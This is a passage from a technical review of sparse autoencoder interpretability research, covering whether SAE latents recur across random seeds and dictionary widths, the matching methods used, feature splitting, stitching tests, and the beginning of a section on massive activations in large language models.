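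In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, allowing only a few neurons in each MLP to be active at once. These neurons are highly interpretable, so they can serve as known units for testing other methods. Transcoders trained on the MLPs' inputs and outputs matched the neurons' directions with 52.6% higher cosine similarity than SAEs trained only on the outputs. Unlike artificial data, these activations come from a model that predicts text, but its design forces the neurons to specialise, and an ordinary 8B model may not have such clear units in its residual stream.

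## Whether latents recur across random seeds

Without known features to check an SAE's latents against, researchers can retrain the SAE with a different random seed and compare the two sets of latents. The seed determines the random weights from which training starts. If only the seed changes, a latent that represents something in the model should appear in both sets. If it doesn't, a claim that the model has a feature for X may depend on the SAE's starting weights.

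### How to match latents

The latents of an SAE have no meaningful order, so latent 500 in one SAE may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. Researchers therefore look for pairs with similar directions. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, use this procedure:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every encoder direction in one SAE and every encoder direction in the other. Pair the latents one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing.
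2. Do the same with the decoder directions.
3. Count a latent as shared if both pairings give it the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7.

A blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where both authors work, explains that the 0.7 threshold excludes over 99% of the latents for which the encoder and decoder pairings disagree. The threshold is far above chance but not strict, because directions with a similarity of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart.

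Two latents can have the same decoder direction but different encoder directions. In the absorption example, suppose one SAE has a latent for words starting with S whose encoder and decoder directions are both s. In the other SAE, latents for "short" and "seven" have absorbed those two words, so the general latent has the encoder direction s − t − u, where t and u are the directions for the two words, perpendicular to s and to each other. Its decoder direction is still s. The decoder similarity is therefore 1, but the encoder similarity is 1/√3, or 0.58. Paulo and Belrose would not count this latent as shared, although it would pass a test of decoder directions alone. If only "short" had been absorbed, the encoder similarity would be 0.71 and the pair would just pass their test.

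A simpler method, nearest-neighbour matching, gives each latent its most similar counterpart, even if another latent has the same one. The two methods can disagree, as in this invented case with two latents from each SAE:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and both pass. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives 0.95 + 0.10 = 1.05, while pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.60 + 0.80 = 1.40, so it chooses the second. A1 then fails, although it is almost identical to B1.

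Such cases seem to be rare. Paulo and Belrose found almost the same share of matches with either method, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%. The methods differ much more in the time and memory they need. EleutherAI needed 8 hours and over 300 GB of memory to run the Hungarian algorithm on 131,000 latents. The time grows with the cube of the width, so a million latents would take about 170 days.

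A match in direction doesn't guarantee that two latents have the same effect. Li (2026) tested this on image models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, separately removing the contributions of a latent and its counterpart from another seed, then comparing the changes in the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary width, 12% to 70% of pairs passed, and none passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions. These pairs included weak matches, but the similarities that best predicted a pass were at least 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. A decoder similarity of 0.7 is much too low to establish that two latents have the same effect. Even if two such latents always fire together and equally strongly, the difference between the vectors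 they add is 77% as long as either vector.

### The 30% result for Llama 3 8B

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, using the same text and changing only the seed. The two SAEs shared only 30% of their latents.

The 30% figure for Llama is the best known for a model of this size, but it comes from SAEs trained on the output of a feedforward block (MLP), not on the residual stream. Residual-stream SAEs had less overlap between seeds than MLP SAEs in GPT-2 and SmolLM, both small models, but not in Pythia. The figure for Llama's residual stream could therefore be lower or higher than 30%.

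Most of the paper's detailed tests use Pythia-160M, again on an MLP's output. With 32,768 latents and 8 billion training tokens, two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. EleutherAI's earlier post reported 53% for the same kind of SAE and the same definition of a shared latent. Among nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell more and more slowly as the team added seeds, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. That suggests some latents would remain unmatched however many SAEs one trained, although nine seeds are a small basis for that prediction.

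Many unmatched latents have clear descriptions. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 on detection. That latent's assigned counterpart had a similarity of 0.10 and a vague description of characters inside longer words. Latents that recurred in more SAEs had higher detection scores on average, but some interpretable latents evidently appear in one training run and not in another.

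The overlap fell as the dictionary became wider or k increased, and it rose with longer training. EleutherAI's post had suggested that different seeds might absorb different concepts, as in the example with "short" and "seven". Paulo and Belrose later argued that absorption isn't the main cause of the differences between seeds, because it gets worse with longer training and with fewer active latents, whereas the overlap improves in both cases.

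Other results also suggest that latents recur across seeds more often in small dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports matches for 91.8% of latents at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the widest SAEs also had twice the k of the others. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that an average of 14 of the 15 latents in a dictionary for ORZ-7B matched across seeds. This is a rare result for a 7B model, but it is weak evidence about dictionaries with thousands of times as many latents.

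Released SAEs can be unsuitable for such comparisons because they may share a seed. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same one. Suppose a latent in each of two SAEs starts from the same random direction, ends with cosine similarity c to it, and otherwise moves in a direction unrelated to the other's. The final similarity between the two latents is then c². If c is 0.9, their similarity is 0.81, so they would match even though the SAEs had learned nothing in common. Paulo and Belrose warn that the shared seed probably explains some of the success of an earlier study that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

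### The stable and unstable latents of GPT-2

Comparing two SAEs shows whether a latent recurred once, but not how often it would recur. To estimate that, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream after layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, a k of 64 and a billion training tokens. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. The latent's reappearance rate is that count divided by 95, so a latent found in 76 of the other SAEs has a rate of 0.80.

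On average, about 75% of latents had a match in one other SAE. Paulo and Belrose's corresponding figures are 30% and 42%, but Gerasimov's test is easier to pass because it ignores the encoder.

The team calls a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05, so an unstable latent appears in no more than four of the 95 other SAEs. About 52% of the latents were stable and 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must have had an average rate of about 0.6, so the dictionary does not divide neatly into stable and unstable latents.

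Stable and unstable latents tended to respond to different things. A typical stable latent fired on "no longer" and similar negations, while a typical unstable one fired on words beginning with "wr". Among descriptions with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of those for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable ones. Given only the description, GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy on 100 test cases.

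Unstable latents also contributed less. They fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this, the team removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones and measured the damage to the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions. Removing the unstable latents still did much less harm, even though it removed about 1.6 times as many firings at these average rates. This is good evidence about typical latents, but an average over random samples doesn't rule out instability among a few of the most important ones.

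### A shared space with different axes

A latent may fail to recur because the second SAE describes the same part of the activation space with different directions. Suppose that one SAE covers a three-dimensional space with latents along its axes, (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and that another uses

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

These three directions are also perpendicular to each other and span the same space, but no latent from one SAE has a similarity above 0.67 to any latent from the other, so none match.

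Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that the unstable latents of different SAEs span largely the same space, even though their individual directions differ. The main dimensions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents captured another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as they captured the first SAE's.

The space is smaller than the one that stable latents occupy. Its effective dimension, a measure of how many dimensions the directions spread over, was still roughly 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. For equally large sets of stable latents, it was about 620.

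An artificial example shows that a shared space can produce this instability. The team built activations in 32 dimensions from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every SAE, but those in the plane had a reappearance rate of only about 0.25. The researchers say this demonstrates a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it causes every unstable latent in a language model. Such instability would be natural if some of the model's concepts each occupy several dimensions.

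### Variants, longer training and a random model

Gerasimov's team repeated the experiment with other SAE variants on the same layer of GPT-2. All had 16,384 latents.

| Variant | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
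| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs are by far the most repeatable, as Paulo and Belrose also found, but they reconstruct worst. Poor reconstruction can't fully explain their stability, because the ReLU SAE with an L0 of 91 explains about as much variance as the TopK SAE with an L0 of 32 but has about a ninth as many unstable latents. JumpReLU offers the best compromise, since at an L0 of 93 it matches the reconstruction of TopK at 80 with a third as many unstable latents. Small differences in the table mean little, because another comparison in the paper gives different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for a TopK SAE with the same layer, width and k.

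With more training, the share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens. The share of stable latents kept rising, but more and more slowly.

The team also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of their latents recurred across seeds, over a wide range of similarity thresholds. Yet the latents' written descriptions could still get high detection scores, much as Heap and colleagues had found. Recurrence is therefore better than detection scores at distinguishing SAEs trained on a real model from those trained on a random one.

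Only some of these findings extend to other models. Gerasimov and colleagues also measured the shares of stable and unstable TopK latents in Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, at three layers and three widths each. In Gemma 2 2B, 48% to 68% of latents were stable and at most 4.2% were unstable. The unstable share varied more in Pythia, where at layer 7 it was 6% at a width of 16,384 but 47% at 65,536. In GPT-2's layer 7, the unstable share fell slightly as the dictionary grew, so the harmful effect of width that Paulo and Belrose found is not universal.

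The tests of removing latents, the shared spaces, the plateau, the comparison of variants and the random-model control all come from GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as an 8B model.

### Scores settle before the latents do

Ghosh and colleagues provide the most relevant residual-stream data for 7–13B models. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and matched each one with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The ranges in the table cover BatchTopK SAEs with k = 80 and k = 160. The last two columns use Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent.

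| Training tokens | Loss recovered | Description score | Probing, 1 latent | Shared with reference, BatchTopK | Shared with reference, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.984–0.987 | 0.852–0.854 | 0.703–0.738 | 1.1% | 18.6% |
| 25 million | 0.986–0.989 | 0.867–0.869 | 0.692 | 8.8% | 25.2% |
| 50 million | 0.986–0.991 | 0.854–0.867 | 0.683–0.692 | 18.2% | 29.5% |
| 500 million | 0.989–0.991 | 0.838–0.866 | 0.646–0.669 | – | – |

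Trained on a hundredth of the data, the BatchTopK SAE nearly matches the reference on loss recovered and descriptions, and beats it on probing. But only about one in 90 of its latents has a close counterpart in the reference. Someone who relied only on the usual scores would stop training far too early to get repeatable latents.

The share of latents that match across seeds depends a lot on the threshold. At 50 million training tokens, 18.2% of BatchTopK latents match at a threshold of 0.7, 49.5% at 0.5 and 72.8% at 0.3. In this shorter run, the directions of most latents are roughly similar across seeds but not the same.

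Differences in the number of training steps may explain part of the improvement. Ghosh and colleagues say that they used the same number of steps for every amount of data, but also that they used each selected activation only once. These statements seem incompatible, because with their batches of 2,048, one pass would take about 2,400 steps for five million activations and 244,000 for 500 million. The SAEs with less data may therefore also have been trained for far fewer steps.

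The compared SAEs also seem to have started from the same random weights. The paper gives three example pairs from Gemma 2 2B, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). With independent seeds and 16,384 latents, the chance of two such matches in three randomly chosen pairs would be about one in 90 million. The 2782 pair is especially informative because its average similarity is below 0.2 and the two descriptions differ, so the latents may share little more than a trace of their starting direction.

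A shared initialisation would also explain why the encoder and decoder pairings often agreed on Qwen3-8B. With 5 million training tokens, the two pairings gave the same counterpart for 66% of BatchTopK latents, although only 1.1% were similar enough to count as shared. Ghosh and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that recognisable counterparts emerge early. But if latent 2782, for example, started with the same weights in both SAEs, both pairings could easily match it before either SAE had learned much.

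The Qwen figures are therefore not an estimate of recurrence across seeds. A shared initialization would make them too high, while comparing a briefly trained SAE with a fully trained one would make them too low. They do show that an SAE can score well long before its latents settle, whether or not the SAEs shared an initialization.

### Arbitrary dictionaries or a stable core?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the activation space but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M and found an average decoder similarity of about 0.80 after one-to-one matching.

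That figure doesn't mean that 80% of latents recurred. The team had also picked the training settings that gave the most consistent results. Latents that fired less than about twice in a million tokens averaged 0.51 in similarity to their counterparts, while the most common ones averaged 0.96. When a language model rated how similar the written descriptions of matched latents were, from 1 to 10, the most similar pairs of latents scored 8.3 on average and the least similar 1.7.

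Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If two dictionaries both perfectly reconstruct a sufficiently varied set of activations using k latents per activation, and no two different combinations of k latents give the same result, the dictionaries are identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. Real SAEs never reconstruct perfectly, so this guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them. The theorem also uses a set of k × C² activations, where C is the number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary. For 16,384 latents and a k of 64, this is more than 10³⁶⁰ activations. Far fewer might be enough, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

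Their results on artificial data help explain why two SAEs can learn different latents even when both represent the true features well. When they trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 known features, the average similarity between the features and their best-matching latents was 0.95, but the average similarity between two SAEs was only 0.77. Because there were more latents than features, each run could represent the same feature in several acceptable ways.

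On this evidence, dictionaries are not arbitrary. A similarity of 0.7 would almost never occur by chance in thousands of dimensions, and the stable latents largely disappear when the language model's weights are random. The results on small models fit the description of a stable core of latents with an ambiguous remainder, but in a wide SAE on an 8B model the core may be a minority of the latents. None of these studies measured recurrence between two wide, fully trained residual-stream SAEs on a 7–13B model. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs that differ only in their seeds, so this could be measured without training new ones.

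A latent can also recur across seeds without being correct. When L0 is too low, training favors latents that mix features, as shown earlier, whatever the seed, so the same wrong latent could appear in every run. The SAEs in these studies were also trained on the same data, and Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov's team, kept that data in the same order. A latent that recurs across seeds might still disappear with different training text.

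### Making dictionaries more repeatable

One remedy is to train several SAEs and combine the latents that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues do this as follows:

1. Pool the decoder directions from several SAEs and drop any direction that has a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool.
2. Estimate how often each remaining direction appears across the SAEs.
3. Start a new SAE from the 16,384 most frequent ones.
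4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable latents, even when the pool came from a modest number of SAEs. It scored slightly higher on probing with one latent (0.673 vs. 0.656) and on descriptions (0.850 vs. 0.818). An SAE built from the least frequent directions did worse than one trained from random weights on the same 2 million tokens.

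Some latents in the pooled SAE became less repeatable again during the final training, which the team takes as a sign that less stable directions can help reconstruction. Pooling also discards latents that only one run finds, and some of those are interpretable, like the one for Supreme Court citations. A researcher looking for as many concepts as possible might do better to keep the whole pool. Either way, training ten SAEs like those of Korznikov and colleagues would take about 120 hours on an A100.

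*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights to the training loss. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, this raised the share of live latents that recurred across three seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left about 90% of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 latents still live at a k of 40. By these figures, the number of shared latents rose much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn similar ones, but they didn't test this.

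Gerasimov's team also tried giving more weight to errors in directions where the activations vary little. This made the latents more stable but reconstruction substantially worse.

A claim about a single latent only requires looking for that latent in a few more training runs. Finding it in all three of three other SAEs is encouraging but weak evidence, since a latent that reappears in only 37% of runs would pass this test one time in twenty. With ten other SAEs, a latent that reappears in 74% of runs would pass equally often.

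## Whether latents survive a change of dictionary size

A latent that appears in ten training runs may still depend on the dictionary width those runs shared. In a wider dictionary, several more specific latents can replace it, which researchers call splitting. Bricken and colleagues found an early case in 2023 with base64, a way of writing data as plain characters. A smaller SAE had one latent for base64, while a larger one had three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

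### One latent for punctuation becomes three

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* uses punctuation to illustrate splitting, and a small calculation shows why it happens. Suppose the model represents every punctuation mark with a shared direction p plus a direction for the particular mark, so a comma's activation is p + comma. Assume also that there are three equally common marks, and that all four directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The table compares the best possible dictionaries with one and three punctuation latents to a dictionary whose four latents match the model's features.

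| Latents for punctuation | Directions | Active per mark | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | p plus a third of each specific direction | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | p + comma; p + full stop; p + question mark | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | p; comma; full stop; question mark | 2 | 0 |

Only the dictionary with four latents matches the model's own features, but it uses two active latents to represent each mark. The dictionary with three latents uses only one, so sparsity favours it. No latent then fires on punctuation in general, although the shared punctuation direction p is still part of all three latents' directions.

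A latent from a small dictionary can persist in a wider one, where a matching latent fires on the same tokens, or it can split into several more specific latents. The wider dictionary can also contain a new latent for something the small one missed. Absorption lies between persisting and splitting, because the general latent remains but fails to fire on some of the tokens it should.

If only directions are compared, a latent that has split can appear to have survived. In the example, each of the three narrow latents has a cosine similarity of 0.82 to the original, well above the usual threshold of 0.7. Comparing activations works better. Suvorikova and colleagues show that if a latent splits cleanly into parts, its activation similarity to each part is the square root of that part's share of its squared activation. For three equal parts this is √(1/3), or 0.58, which is below the threshold.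 For two equal parts it is 0.71, which still passes.

### Stitching: new information or a rewording?

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, introduced a way to tell new latents from finer versions of old ones. SAE stitching adds a latent from a large SAE to a small one and measures the reconstruction error again. If the latent has value h and a decoder direction d of length 1, the small SAE's error e becomes e − h d, and the squared error changes by

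h² − 2h (e · d)

So the squared error falls if e · d, the component of e along d, is larger than h/2. For a latent with h = 2, if the small SAE completely misses what the latent represents, e · d is about 2 and adding the latent lowers the squared error by about 4. If the small SAE already covers it, e · d is about 0 and the squared error rises by about 4, because the reconstruction now includes what the latent represents twice.

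Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes, using eight for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two from Gemma Scope for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 SAE, 657 had no counterpart in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7. Adding those 657 to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, about half the gap between the two SAEs. One of them fired on "make sure", and the closest latents in the smallest SAE had a similarity to it of only about 0.3. Differences between training runs can't explain most of these new latents, because 94% of latents had a counterpart when the team compared SAEs of the same size.

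The remaining latents overlapped with old ones, so the team swapped them in groups, removing latents from the small SAE and inserting the related ones from the large SAE. This almost always lowered the number of active latents. Some groups weren't simple splits, because one latent in the large SAE resembled several in the small one. For example, a small dictionary might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with two of them. A larger dictionary can have a latent for each of the nine combinations, so it needs only one.

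The similarity threshold was a shortcut to avoid testing every combination, and its value depended on the model. It separated new latents from overlapping ones at about 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B, so a latent with a similarity of 0.5 would count as new in GPT-2 and overlapping in Gemma. For an 8B model, measuring the change in error is safer than borrowing either threshold.

### Latents made of other latents

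The team then looked for combinations like "blue square" with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four to reconstruct each of the 49,152 decoder directions in a GPT-2 SAE. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

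These decompositions are at least roughly meaningful. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from that SAE and retraining the encoder made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

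Leask and colleagues define a canonical set of units as one that is unique, complete and atomic (its units can't be divided further). Small SAEs are incomplete, since larger ones capture features they miss, and many latents in large SAEs aren't atomic. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical dictionary and that researchers should choose the width that suits their task. They are still unsure whether canonical units exist at all.

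The case for incompleteness is the stronger of the two. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the Einstein latent may also contain something specific to Einstein. The SAEs' sparsity could also have caused the combinations. The widest GPT-2 SAE had 128 times as many latents as the narrowest, but L0 stayed between 35 and 44 throughout. In the punctuation example, a tight limit on active latents makes "p + comma" preferable to separate latents for punctuation and commas.

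### The theory of atomic features

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, by Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, is much more optimistic about wide dictionaries. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, which it calls atoms. If the inputs cover the combinations of atoms richly enough, any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many active latents on some inputs. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg then prove what they call the recovery principle. A well-trained dictionary with m latents recovers every atom i for which

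pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the atom is active, T(m) is the combined frequency of all atoms too rare to be among the m most common, and C is a constant. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the list of recovered atoms gets longer. The guarantee is weak, however. If frequency falls with the square of an atom's rank, a dictionary 32 times as wide is sure to recover less than six times as many atoms. Simulated SAEs recovered far more than the theorem promises. The proof also requires the dictionary to use the right number of active latents.

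The theory makes three predictions:

1. Many latents in a small SAE have matches in every larger SAE trained on the same data.
2. SAEs trained on different data share many latents, because some atoms are common in both.
3. A large enough SAE has latents for both a general feature and its special cases, so a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return.

The team tested them with TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072, raising k from 32 to 128 as the width grew. On the first prediction, 72.6% of the latents at a width of 4,096 in one model and 69.4% in the other had a match in all five larger dictionaries. That test compared decoder directions, which can hide a split. When the team compared activations instead, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%, so most of the matches don't depend on directions alone.

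These percentages mean more beside the seed-matching figures from the same paper, which cover one of the two models:

| Width | Matched in a second run at this width | Matched in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At a width of 512, changing the dictionary size clearly removes many latents that would recur in a second run of the same size. At 32,768, most of the latents that don't persist would probably be missing from such a run too. But the test is stricter for the smaller dictionary, because a latent at width 512 has to survive in eight larger dictionaries and one at 32,768 in only two.

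To test the second prediction, the team trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of text, and 26% to 59% of latents matched between any two SAEs. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, at most 15% of directions matched, and usually almost none did.

The third prediction held on average for word prefixes, the locations of cities and the classification of species. At every level of all three hierarchies, single latents detected the categories best at a width of 65,536 or 131,072. For words beginning with "a", a general latent disappeared and then returned as the width increased. At a width of 512, one latent caught at least 88% of the words in each of four groups, those beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the most general latent still caught all the "ah" words but only 24% to 39% of each other group, and those groups had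 latents of their own. At 131,072, a general latent again caught at least 93% of each group, and each group also had its own latent.

But k rose along with the width, and the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries had the same k as the largest ones. The splitting in this example therefore seems to come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This could reconcile the theory with the GPT-2 results, where L0 hardly changed as the dictionaries grew.

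### What exists for 7–13B residual streams

These tests used two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which turn a whole text into a single vector for purposes such as search. Vectors from llama-embed-nemotron-8b have 4,096 dimensions, like those in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, but a vector that summarises a text may be organised differently from one used to predict the next token. The paper names residual streams as a natural next test.

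None of the studies discussed here ran such a test on a 7–13B model. Two checked whether a broader conclusion holds when the width changes, but they did not follow individual latents. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) repeated its comparison of languages, scripts and wordings on Gemma 3 27B with 262,000 latents instead of 16,000, and got nearly identical trends across layers. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used three widths from Gemma Scope 2 and found broadly stable patterns at layer 22 but less stable ones at layer 7. On one task at layer 7, the share of latents in a category of interest rose from 20% to 40%, then fell back to 20% as the width increased. Gemma Scope's layer 20 SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, with widths from 16,384 to 1,048,576, would allow a direct test of the first prediction.

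### When a concept isn't a single direction

Some latents may keep splitting because the model's concept has no natural parts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) study continuous concepts, such as years, temperatures and colours, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* In layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, the activations for such a concept lie along a curved, low-dimensional shape, or manifold, such as a loop for the days of the week.

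Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing to midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. can reconstruct every time exactly if two may be active at once. Four latents pointing to 3 a.m., 9 a.m., 3 p.m. and 9 p.m. do equally well, like the rotated axes in the discussion of seeds. If only one latent may be active at a time, each has to cover its own arc of the circle, and the mean squared error is 0.18 with four latents, 0.05 with eight and 0.013 with sixteen. A wider dictionary can always reduce the error a little by dividing the circle into smaller arcs, and there is no correct number of arcs.

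Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two ways for an SAE to represent a manifold. It can capture the manifold with a small, fixed group of latents that together span it, or tile the manifold with latents that each respond to one region. They trained five kinds of SAE on the Llama layer, with 32,768 and 65,536 latents, and found a mixture of capture and tiling that they call dilution, in which many partly redundant latents share a manifold. In most of the SAEs, some of the latents that represent years responded to the last digit, firing every ten years, while others carried information about the decade.

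This is direct evidence about a residual stream of the right size, but it doesn't show how much of the splitting in real dictionaries has this cause, because the team didn't follow latents from one width to the other. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg also argue that ordinary atoms can produce curved shapes if they tend to be active together, so manifolds wouldn't refute their theory. Under their theory, atoms should stop splitting once the dictionary is wide enough and k is right, whereas the pieces of a continuous shape could go on shrinking as the dictionary grows.

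### What Matryoshka training keeps, and what it costs

Matryoshka SAEs counter splitting by training the first latents to reconstruct the activation without the later ones. In a small model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had latents of their own. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept the general latent intact and also had the specific ones.

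The main test of the method used SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At an L0 of 40, the differences from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE were large:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Training with five nested dictionaries also took about 50% longer. Reconstruction is only slightly worse, but the hedging described earlier is another drawback. Matryoshka training also assumes that concepts form a hierarchy from general to specific. It is not obvious how this would work for concepts arranged in a circle, where no position is more general than another.

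### Checking a latent in Llama 3.1 8B across two widths

He et al. compared a few latents between Llama Scope's narrow and wide dictionaries (32,768 and 131,072 latents) at layer 15. They started from a latent for harmful historical events and looked at its nearest neighbours in both dictionaries. The wide dictionary had a latent that fired only on Brexit, while the most similar latent in the narrow one covered historical movements in general. They take this as proof that wider SAEs learn entirely new features. But if the narrow latent already fires on text about Brexit, the Brexit latent could be a split of it rather than a new feature. They don't report a stitching test, which would distinguish the two.

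A fuller check on a latent from the narrow dictionary could go as follows:

1. **Run both SAEs on the same activations.** A million tokens of text not used in training would give about 1,500 firings for an average latent in the narrow dictionary and 380 in the wide one. Rare latents need more.
2. **List candidates in two ways.** Take the wide latents with the most similar decoder directions, and those that most often fire on the same tokens. Direction alone can miss a counterpart. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) shows a latent whose matches in two other runs had similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79 but responded to the same kind of context. Chance similarity is no guide either, because the most similar pair among 131,072 random directions reaches only about 0.10.
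3. **Measure the overlap in both directions.** If the narrow latent fires on 1,000 tokens and one wide latent fires on 950 of them and little else, it has persisted. If three wide latents cover 480, 300 and 150 separate tokens, it has split. With equal firing strengths, their activation similarities would be 0.69, 0.55 and 0.39, so a pairwise test at 0.7 would wrongly report that the latent had vanished.
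4. **Stitch in any related wide latent that seems new.** Add its contribution to the narrow SAE's reconstruction wherever it fires. If the squared error falls, it adds information.
5. **Compare strengths at the same tokens.** Noël found that latents from two Gemma Scope SAEs often peak on different tokens even when their directions are nearly identical. Comparing each latent's own strongest passages can therefore make a good match look like a poor one.

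If no counterpart turns up, the width may not be the reason. Llama Scope has only one training run per width, so a latent that varies between runs would look the same as one lost because the dictionary is larger. A second run at 32,768 latents would help distinguish them. Both of its dictionaries also use a k of 50, a setup in which general latents should split according to the atomic theory. Gemma Scope 2 offers several values of L0 at each width for Gemma 3 12B, so a researcher can check whether a missing general latent returns when the wide dictionary may use more latents per token. Goodfire's SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B allows neither comparison because its public release has only one dictionary, which has 65,536 latents according to *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026).

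## How one dominant direction distorts the scores

Matching latents across seeds and widths weights every latent equally, but researchers often closely examine only the latents whose removal does the most damage. In many 7–13B models, a single direction in the residual stream strongly affects which latents those are and can make a poor reconstruction look almost perfect.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

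The dominant direction comes from a few very large activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, where a typical coordinate of the residual stream has a magnitude of about 0.2. Among the roughly 40,000 values for a short text, at most four were far larger, and the largest was about 2,000. These always occurred in the same two coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

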